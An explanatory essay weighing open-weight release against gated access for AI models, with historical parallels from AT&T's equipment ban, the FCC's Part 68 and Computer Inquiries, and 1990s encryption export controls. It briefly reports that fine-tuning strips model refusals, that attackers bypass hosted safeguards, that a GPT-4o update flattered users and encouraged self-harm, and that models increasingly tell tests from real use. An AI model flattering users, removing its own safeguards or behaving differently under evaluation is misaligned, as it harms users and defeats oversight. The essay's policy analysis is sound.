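# Open-weight AI models or gated access: the safety arguments and the comparison with the fight for an open internet

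## What it means to release a model's weights or keep them behind a gate

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many of the strongest models are instead offered through gated access, which means the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers use it through a website or programming interface on the developer's terms. People who want to limit open release think that frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, are becoming too dangerous to release when the release can't be undone. Their opponents answer that such limits do little for safety and shield a few large firms from competition. They often add that openness won the same fight over the telephone network and the early internet.

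### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. The largest open-weight models of mid-2026 have more than two trillion of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in rented computing, a modest sum even then.

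Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own records. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so more fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the other model's answers, so a rival with an ordinary customer account can try it. Gated access therefore protects a model's weights much better than it protects the model's abilities.

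How well a safeguard against misuse lasts depends mostly on where it is located. A model's refusals are built into its weights, while the filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs running alongside it. Monitoring and account bans work only if the traffic passes through the developer's systems.

### The steps from a closed service to a full release

| Release option | What the user gets | Safeguards that still work |
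|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers from the developer's servers | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans, later fixes, withdrawal |
| Approved users only, hosted | The same, for vetted people | All of those, plus identity checks |
| Approved users only, by download | A copy, under contract | Vetting and the contract; refusals if the holder leaves them in |
| Downloadable weights | A copy, for anyone | Gaps in knowledge left by filtered training data; refusals until someone removes them |
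| Weights with data and code | A copy and the means to rebuild it | The same, though a well-funded group could rebuild the model without the filtering |

A developer loses most of its control over a model once people can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

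Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and customers have used it to override a model's refusals without having the weights.

Approved access takes several forms. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest copying the biomedical archives that release sensitive data only to credentialed researchers, or giving researchers a "sandbox" where they can experiment on a model without access to the raw weights. Approved downloads depend on every recipient keeping the file private, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the March 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model as proof of how hard that is to enforce. A developer can also widen access in stages.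 Z.AI, a Chinese company, gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can leave the filters off. Removing the model's refusals takes slightly more work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "unlearning", methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best versions. The longest-lasting measure is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues find that this works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as toxicity. A user can also paste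 the missing facts into the prompt.

Publishing the data and code along with the weights gives up little further control and lets outsiders learn more about the model. With the weights alone, they cannot trace a model's bias to the texts it came from or check whether the test questions were in its training data. For this reason, James Landay of Stanford HAI calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". Özcan and colleagues see a drawback to releasing everything, because the training materials also help attackers.

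### The safety case for gating

1. Nobody can recall weights after release.
2. Anyone who holds them can remove the refusals and filters, and can pass the altered model on.
3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot detect misuse or cut anyone off.
4. Some models give, or soon will give, real help with severe harm, such as making a pathogen or attacking critical infrastructure.
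5. Keeping the weights back would deny that help to at least some of the people who want it.

Therefore developers should keep models above some level of capability behind a gate.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three premises. Tse and colleagues accept them, and their framework was jointly produced by the research group Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes its own weights. Kapoor and colleagues, who are much more doubtful about the danger, list the same facts as defining properties of open models.

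The second premise is stronger than it first looks, because criminals don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Running and retraining the largest models takes serious hardware and skill, but once one competent team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else only has to download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

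Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, there is also an argument for delay. A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. This argument is stronger when tests before release are unreliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. But delay also disadvantages everyone who would have used the open model in the meantime.

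The main disagreement is about premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 depends on the model, so it can be false this year and true the next. Premise 5 depends on what other developers release, because gating one model does little if an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and kept it gated. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, which is free to download, scored higher on aggregate benchmarks, though they concede that those benchmarks do not measure the risk Anthropic was worried about.

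### The safety case for openness

1. Outsiders who hold the weights can inspect the model, check its developer's claims and find flaws the developer missed.
2. Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and can adapt them and run them on their own machines.
3. No single company's breach, outage or change of policy takes the technology away from everyone at once.
4. Power over what models may do, and for whom, spreads beyond a few firms and governments.
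5. These gains outweigh the harm that open release adds.

Therefore developers should be free to publish weights, at least until someone shows that the added harm is large.

The first premise has the best support. Researchers often need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and the release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. But as Landay notes, weights do not reveal how a developer built the model.

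A bank's security team can use a downloaded model to look for holes in its own software, but a thief can use the same model to find them. Tse and colleagues think open release can make a society more resilient, provided that defences improve faster than the attackers do. That may be true for some kinds of threat and not others. Finding a software flaw helps a defender who can patch it within a day, but it helps much less if the flaw is in equipment that nobody updates.

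The third premise supports arguments on both sides, because openness removes dependence on a single company that could fail but could also fix problems for everyone. Kapoor and colleagues argue that customised open models make applications more varied, and so less likely to fail together. They compare the danger of uniformity with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that caused enormous trouble because so many computers relied on processors with similar designs. Tse and colleagues point out the opposite risk. If thousands of products descend from a few open models, they inherit the same flaws, and no central operator can push out a repair.

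Releasing a model's weights spreads power among firms that build applications, but it is doubtful that it does so further down the supply chain. A small firm can build on a model it could never have trained, but the release doesn't give it chips. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) traces the supply chain down to a handful of chip designers, one dominant manufacturer and a shortage of electricity, and releasing weights changes none of these.

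### Marginal risk

Gating is worth its drawbacks only if it prevents harm that people could not cause by other means, and openness is acceptable only if it adds less harm than it prevents. Kapoor and colleagues supplied the standard term, marginal risk, for the harm an open release adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow. They divide the assessment of this risk into six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

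1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add to step 2 once the defences in step 3 have done their work.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with help from the models.
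6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. A study might show, for example, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not test whether a web search does the same. They added that such a gap does not make a study wrong. It leaves the marginal risk unknown, which does not mean the risk is low.

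They also applied the same method to two examples and found that the danger of open models depended on the misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, the models could run on a phone, and there was no plausible way to recall them.

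The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with both open and closed models already available. That is reasonable for a single release. But every open release raises the baseline for the next one, so if the whole industry uses this comparison, each developer can truthfully report adding very little risk. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can compound into a large one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps also do not weigh benefits against risks and cannot catch a danger that nobody has thought of.

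### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The charge that safety rules protect large firms has an economic theory behind it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. He wrote that an industry can want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. One of his examples is the load limits that Texas and Louisiana set in the 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those serving only one station could carry twice as much.

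Economists now use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, for example by raising their rivals' costs. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. The article also supports a simple charge of capture less than people tend to assume. Stigler thought politics gave small firms more influence than their market share would, and showed that the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas three times as generous, relative to their size, as the largest did.

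A milder theory fits the AI dispute better. The blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour big, established firms. Drug approval is the usual example, because the required tests keep bad medicines off the market but are far easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. For open-weight models, a rule can do more than raise costs. A law that requires developers to monitor every use of a model, or to patch every copy, makes open release impossible without mentioning it. Nobel and colleagues argue that California's bill S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have had this effect on frontier models.

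In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained how such rules gain support. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The bootleggers profit even though the Baptists are sincere, but that profit is not evidence that the Baptists are wrong about drink.

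In the debate over AI, identifying a company's motives settles very little. A closed developer that asks for licensing may fully believe its warnings and also gain from the licence. Supporters of open weights can also have commercial interests. Özcan and colleagues observe that some firms give models away to raise demand for their other products, and Nvidia, which sells AI chips, signed a July 2026 letter against early restrictions on open weights. A more useful test is whether a narrower rule would give the same protection while shutting out fewer competitors.

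### The comparison with the open internet

In *From Open Internet to Closed AI*, published by Contrary Research on 4 November 2023, the venture investor Kyle Harrison sees a "near-perfect parallel" between the internet and AI. The piece appeared in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI and the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Harrison argues that in the 1990s, internet providers such as AT&T and Verizon lobbied to charge tolls on traffic, Disney and Time Warner lobbied for stricter copyright, and AOL wanted rules that suited its closed service. In his account, they mostly lost. Network neutrality restrained the providers, mass protests stopped the copyright laws, and users forced AOL to open up. Now, he says, OpenAI, Anthropic and other leaders are asking for regulation that only large organisations can satisfy, and he fears that this time the establishment is winning. Harrison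 has backed AI start-ups himself, so Yandle's question applies to him as well.

The chronology is loose, because these events came after the 1990s. Verizon took its name in 2000, AOL made most of its services free in 2006, federal network neutrality rules came in 2010, and the big copyright protests happened in 2012. The copyright industry did rather well in the 1990s. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, and Nobel and colleagues recall that a federal court used it two years later to bar a developer from publishing code that unlocked DVDs.

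The three victories also came about in different ways. Network neutrality was regulation that the government imposed on private companies. The copyright bills died because Congress did not act, and AOL lost to competition. Harrison complains that the government is regulating AI too much, and the copyright fight is the closest parallel of the three.

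## How outside equipment and services were let onto the telephone network, 1956–1996

The telephone network had its own dispute over safety and competition, which began long before the 1990s. For most of the twentieth century AT&T let customers connect only equipment it supplied, arguing that anything else could harm the network. Courts and regulators took more than twenty years to work out how far that was true. Their rulings later let internet providers offer service over ordinary telephone lines.

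In the mid-1950s AT&T carried all long-distance calls and ran local service in areas with more than 80 per cent of American telephones, according to the Second Circuit's antitrust ruling in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983). AT&T was a common carrier, a business legally bound to serve all comers on fair and equal terms, and had to file its prices and conditions, known as tariffs, with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Those tariffs banned "foreign attachments", devices the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T could cut off a customer who used one. The website History of Computer Communications dates the ban to 1911 and reports that AT&T thought it applied even to a plastic cover on the phone book in a public kiosk.

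The ban reflected a real engineering worry, because a telephone sends electricity into wires and exchanges that other people share. AT&T listed four possible harms. Faulty equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line and shock a repair worker. Signals that were too strong, or lines that were badly grounded, could make other customers hear noise or strangers' conversations. A bad dialling mechanism could cause wrong numbers, false busy signals and wrong bills. AT&T argued that one such telephone might not bother its owner much, but many could spoil the service for everyone else.

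### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its makers had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told shops and customers that the cup broke its rules, and in 1948 the makers complained to the FCC, which took seven years to decide. The FCC agreed that the cup did no physical damage to the network but upheld the ban because the person at the other end heard a quieter and slightly distorted voice.

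In the D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956), Judge David Bazelon found it unreasonable to ban the Hush-a-Phone, a device that fit over the mouthpiece to keep calls private. AT&T accepted that callers could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice at least as much. With either the hand or the device, only the two people on the call were affected. Bazelon wrote that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

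The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did no harm. AT&T's new tariff allowed some devices but still barred direct electrical connections, and it barred customers from linking a telephone line to any other communications system.

That last restriction applied to the Carterfone, which the Texan inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. It connected telephone calls to two-way radios, so that someone on an oil rig could talk to the office. An operator placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, and the device passed the conversation to the radio without a wire between the two systems. Carter's company had sold 3,500 by the end of 1966, while AT&T warned customers that they could lose their telephone service for using one.

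This time AT&T argued that it was responsible for making the whole system work, and that nobody would be if outsiders supplied some of the parts. It also argued that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, head of the FCC bureau in charge of telephone companies, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, as opposed to inconveniencing the people who used it.

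The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but would have kept the general ban on other connecting devices, for fear of serious damage to the network. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike, while telephone companies approved their own equipment for the same job. The commissioners did not accept AT&T's ignorance of whether the Carterfone was safe as an excuse for the ban, since AT&T would have barred the device either way. AT&T could revise its technical standards whenever it improved the network, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them. AT&T could also still block equipment that caused actual harm and set reasonable standards for the rest.

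### The rented protective device

In October 1968 AT&T filed a tariff that let customers attach their own equipment only through a protective connecting arrangement, a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. Customers also had to use AT&T's dialling unit. AT&T did not set standards for outside equipment. Twenty-nine parties filed comments, and opponents said the tariff did not do what the Carterfone decision required. The FCC let it take effect without approving it.

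The boxes made it expensive to compete with AT&T. Litton, a company that sold office telephone systems, presented evidence that renting the box cost more than renting a whole telephone from AT&T. That cost shut rivals out of the home market. Litton said it also prevented sales of small office systems with five lines or fewer, which made up over 90 per cent of that part of the market. One annoyed customer, Higdon (1992), recalled in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?* paying $100 for installation and $5.50 a month to connect an answering machine at home. Many businesses still paid, and 1.16 million boxes were in use by July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

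Meanwhile the FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the boxes were necessary. The Academy's panel had an AT&T executive and a vice president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, sitting with engineers from Xerox, Univac and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its findings, in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), gave something to each side:

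- Uncontrolled connection would harm the network. The panel confirmed the dangers from high voltages, unbalanced lines, excessive signals and faulty dialling.
- AT&T's limits on signals matched what the network could actually handle.
- Experts could write down the possible harms, and the protections against them, clearly enough for people of ordinary technical competence to follow.
- Either AT&T's boxes or an official programme of standards and enforced certification could protect the network. Neither would hold back innovation much.

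The National Academy of Sciences told the FCC that either method could work, alone or combined with the other, and that the choice between them depended on economic and social questions outside its panel's remit. AT&T nevertheless later told a court that the panel had, on balance, favoured its boxes. The panel judged the dangers by analysing how the network worked, and did not show that customers' equipment was often causing trouble.

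### Registration replaces permission

In late 1975 the FCC chose certification, in rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer could register a model of telephone, modem or answering machine by showing that it met 112 pages of published procedures and technical specifications. Customers could then plug in any unit of that model without renting a box. AT&T's own new equipment had to meet the same standards. Anyone who preferred not to register could keep using the boxes. The FCC extended the scheme in 1976 to office switchboards that contained protective circuits, and dropped that condition in 1978.

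Under one of the Part 68 rules, reprinted in a product manual on ManualsLib, AT&T and other telephone companies could still disconnect a harmful device, without warning if necessary. They then had to tell the customer, allow time for a repair and explain how to complain to the FCC.

The new standards covered the same four harms that AT&T had listed, but AT&T no longer judged whether a device was safe. A rival now had to pass a published test set by a public body, and it no longer needed AT&T's equipment to reach its customers. Some proposals for mandatory testing of AI models would require a similar test.

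The Bell companies first estimated that the registration rules would cost them $300 million in the first year, then cut the estimate to $94 million after the FCC simplified the scheme. State regulators were more concerned about home telephone rates, which they kept low partly by letting the companies overcharge for switchboards and extension telephones. They feared that competition would take this money away. A study by their national association estimated the cost to consumers at between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980.

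In the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), two of three judges upheld registration. They thought that states could still subsidise home service by charging businesses more for their lines, and that replacing the rented boxes with registration would change little because customers could already buy outside equipment. Judge Widener dissented, pointing out that few people would buy a telephone if they also had to rent a box for it, so the small losses up to then were weak evidence of what would happen once the boxes went. He wanted the FCC to study the effect on household bills before taking a "largely irreversible" course. This is probably the best economic argument for AT&T's side, but it supports protecting a subsidy and doesn't show that outside telephones were dangerous.

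### Whether AT&T believed its own warnings

AT&T was right that bad equipment could cause harm. In 1974 the FCC backed Phonemate, the maker of a battery-powered answering machine, on the assumption that four batteries couldn't hurt anything. But a design fault meant that the machine could cause harm in some circumstances. Phonemate fixed this by fitting each machine with a protective circuit supplied by AT&T, which showed that an outside manufacturer could build the protection in.

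The evidence of actual harm was much weaker. In 1973 state regulators reviewed 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that it had made the service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. In AT&T's own figures, private lines with at least one customer-owned device produced trouble reports at least 50 per cent more often than lines with only company equipment, and on ordinary lines the gap was above 25 per cent. But a trouble report doesn't establish what caused the trouble, and customers who bought their own equipment may have used their lines more. Better evidence was that 8.5 per cent of customers sending data with their own equipment exceeded the limit on signal power, which can disturb other people's calls. That is a good reason to enforce the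 limit, which certification would also have done.

In a 1972 internal report, AT&T's own staff admitted that unauthorised equipment had spread for years and that the company still could not show that the equipment had hurt anyone. They recommended dropping the boxes. This undercut an argument AT&T could make, that the absence of recorded harm proved little because the ban and the boxes had been protecting the network.

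Other documents suggest that some managers valued the boxes because they limited competition. In early 1968, before the Carterfone decision, AT&T set up a task force to build the strongest case it could against customers owning their telephones. The task force described a compulsory connecting device as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier". An executive said in 1972 that only the "black box" stood between the company and unlimited competition. Two Atlanta hotels had the same brand of switchboard, but only the hotel that bought it from the manufacturer, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed a box.

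Litton sued, and a jury found that AT&T had filed the 1968 tariff and opposed certification in bad faith. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1983. Antitrust law requires damages to be tripled, so AT&T owed $276,774,729 (U.S. District Court, 1985).

AT&T had a serious defence. It feared that if it certified competitors' products itself, the competitors would bring an antitrust suit over every refusal. Its engineers also worried that even a well-made device could do damage if someone installed it badly, and a box on the line would guard against that. The FCC had let the tariff stand for years, and several state regulators agreed with AT&T. In September 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, called the network "too valuable a resource" to expose to a threat that might be irreversible. The appeal judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton, and in a later case against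 AT&T another U.S. District Court refused to treat the Litton findings as settled.

Judging by this record, AT&T's engineers had identified real dangers, and many of them probably believed the ban was necessary. That belief is a much less convincing explanation for the boxes after 1970, when the company knew published standards could protect the network and still fought them. The history supports the test suggested earlier for charges of regulatory capture, because a narrower rule gave the same protection and let competitors in.

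### The Computer Inquiries

Companies were also starting to sell computing over telephone lines, and it was unclear whether the FCC should regulate them as telephone companies. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three Computer Inquiries to decide which of these services fell under communications law. According to History of Computer Communications, Strassburg saw Carterfone as part of the same question because the ban on attachments made it harder to use computers over the telephone network.

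The FCC ended its first inquiry in 1971 by deciding to regulate communications and leave data processing alone, but large telephone companies could sell data processing only through separate companies. The FCC had to decide case by case how to treat services that mixed the two, which became harder as telephone exchanges came to run on computers.

In 1980 the Second Computer Inquiry distinguished more clearly between basic and enhanced services. A basic service, such as carrying a call, moves a customer's information from one place to another without changing it. An enhanced service, such as voicemail, uses computers to change the information, store it or let the customer interact with it.

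The FCC regulated basic services as common carriage and left enhanced services largely unregulated. Telephone companies had to sell their lines to independent enhanced providers on the same terms they gave their own enhanced businesses. AT&T also had to run its enhanced business through a separate company, so it could not easily use telephone revenue to undercut rivals. From 1986, in the Third Computer Inquiry, the FCC tried to replace that separation with rules on equal connections, and the courts twice sent parts of the plan back to the agency.

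The price of the lines mattered as much as the right to use them. AT&T was due to give up its local telephone companies in 1984, and in 1983 the FCC decided that long-distance companies would pay the local ones by the minute for handling their calls. It exempted enhanced providers from these access charges, at first temporarily, to protect them from a sudden rise in costs. They could instead buy ordinary business lines like any other firm.

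In 1987 the FCC proposed to end the exemption. Computer users protested against what they called a "modem tax", and the FCC dropped the plan the next year. Even a small charge would have mattered. At a hypothetical rate of one cent a minute, a customer online for 20 hours a month would have cost the provider an extra $12. By comparison, AOL charged $19.95 a month for unlimited use in late 1996.

### Starting an internet provider in the 1990s

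1. The customer bought a registered modem and plugged it into the telephone socket. Part 68 made the telephone company's permission unnecessary.
2. The provider ordered business lines from the local telephone company, which was a common carrier and had to supply them on its published terms. The provider connected its own registered modems at the other end.
3. The customer's modem dialled a local number. To the telephone network this was an ordinary local call, and many households paid a flat monthly fee for those.
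4. The provider's computers linked the caller to the internet. That made it an enhanced service, so the provider needed no FCC licence and paid no access charges.
5. The provider leased a high-capacity line to a larger internet network, usually from a telephone company, again on published terms.

Neither AT&T nor the local company could veto any of these steps. Jason Oxman, an FCC lawyer, credited the agency for this in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (1999). According to Computerworld's *FCC staffer advises little Net regulation*, the paper named the exemption and equipment deregulation as reasons dial-up access stayed affordable. "Unregulation" describes the internet providers well, but they were free to operate because the FCC regulated the companies that owned the wires. Cable companies had no similar duty to share their lines, which later caused a separate dispute.

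By 1996 the exemption had new opponents. Local telephone companies complained that internet users were tying up exchanges designed for calls of a few minutes. In March 1996 America's Carriers Telecommunication Association, a trade group of smaller long-distance companies, asked the FCC to stop companies from selling new software that let people talk through their computers and avoid long-distance charges. It also asked the FCC to regulate internet calls as a telephone service.

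The association had a point about fairness, since its members paid access charges that supported the local network and the software companies did not. But the FCC could have dealt with that by changing the charges, without taking a new product off the market. The FCC never granted the petition. In a 1998 report to Congress, it declined to treat calls between two computers as a telephone service, though it left open whether it might regulate internet calls between ordinary telephones.

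## United States export controls on encryption, 1991–2000

The FCC could register each model of modem before shops sold it, but encryption software was harder to control because anyone with one copy could make a thousand more. In the 1990s the United States government still tried to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad, and it came to treat posting a program on the internet as exporting it. Of the older disputes, this one most resembles the dispute over open weights, because the government was restricting published software on security grounds.

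### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of history its main users were governments and armies. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had the subject largely to itself. The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List with weapons, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The department had no deadline for deciding, and nobody could challenge its decisions in court. This was an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government used the same kind of control on two AI models in June 2026.

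The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, describes several exceptions to the export controls. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions. Software that only checked passwords or detected tampering came under looser Commerce Department rules. Americans could buy and use any encryption within the United States.

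Companies exported most ordinary software under a 1992 agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association. A mass-market program qualified if it used one of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys and users could not substitute stronger encryption. The study committee looked for an analysis supporting the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the limit was most likely a political compromise.

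### How weak 40 bits was

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method can try them one at a time, and on average will find the right one after trying about half of them.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72,000 trillion | 9.5 days |
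| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | More than 10^20 years |

Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 56 makes a search through every possible key take 65,536 times longer. Lengthening it from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the time by another 4.7 × 10^21, which is too long for any computer that works by trying keys.

The table uses the speed of a real machine, but nobody outside government was known to have one when the 40-bit rule began. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT student did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. The machine's maker put the cost of breaking the message at $584, according to the mailing-list post *More about last Netscape SSL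 cracking*, while Netscape had estimated at least $10,000. Even at $584 a message, reading everyone's shopping orders was still too expensive, but an attacker could easily afford to break one valuable message.

The 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own standard for civilian use, lasted only a little longer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in July 1998. The search was somewhat lucky, covering only about a quarter of the possible keys. EFF (1999) reported that the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found another key in under 23 hours in January 1999.

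### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. It was much stronger than anything the government readily let companies export, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had broken the law. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996) records that at a public briefing that November, an audience member complained about the failure to prosecute him because PGP was "military strength, and it's out there". Convicting Zimmermann could not have recalled the copies, though it might have deterred other programmers.

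In 1993 the US government tried to offer the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) describes how the Clipper chip was supposed to work. The chip encrypted each conversation with an 80-bit key and a cipher designed by the NSA. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the conversation's key. The government held another key that could decrypt this copy, for use when it had legal authority to listen.

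The receiving chip had to check that this field was genuine, or users could send meaningless data in its place. The check used a 16-bit checksum, according to a description quoted in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (Metzger, 1994). There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit values, so a computer could generate random fields until one passed. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found this weakness and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). It let users keep the government's strong cipher while preventing the government from listening in, but it did not let them read other people's calls.

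The National Institute of Standards and Technology replied that Clipper had met its basic design objective and stressed that private users could choose whether to adopt it (NIST, 1994). That choice was a bigger problem than Blaze's attack, because a criminal who distrusted Clipper could use PGP instead. Few people bought the chip. Officials then tried to promote the same idea through export rules. In August 1995, they proposed easing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held a spare key.

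### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. He thought the distinction was absurd and wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. When he asked to publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for the academic paper about it and for a set of instructions in English. After he sued, the department said he was free to publish the paper.

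In December 1996 President Clinton transferred control over exports of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The new rules were not much more consistent than the old ones. Anyone could export a printed book containing a program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, but exporting the same text on a floppy disk or posting it on a public website required a licence.

Two of three Ninth Circuit judges struck down these rules as they applied to source code in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). They reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication therefore restrained speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The rules gave officials unlimited discretion, let them delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and did not require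 them to defend a refusal in court. A scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review might have survived. The majority called its ruling narrow and did not hold that all software is expressive.

Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein used source code to communicate, but thought nearly everyone else wanted it only to encrypt data. In his view, exporting it was more like supplying a tool than making a speech, and Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to his own work.

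Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic version would need a licence if it contained the controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it.

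Neither case produced a final ruling on the controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new rules. The two decisions are also an uncertain precedent for model weights. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn from it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Researchers study weights, so a court might still find some expression in publishing them, but Judge Nelson's objection would be harder to answer.

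### The security agencies' argument

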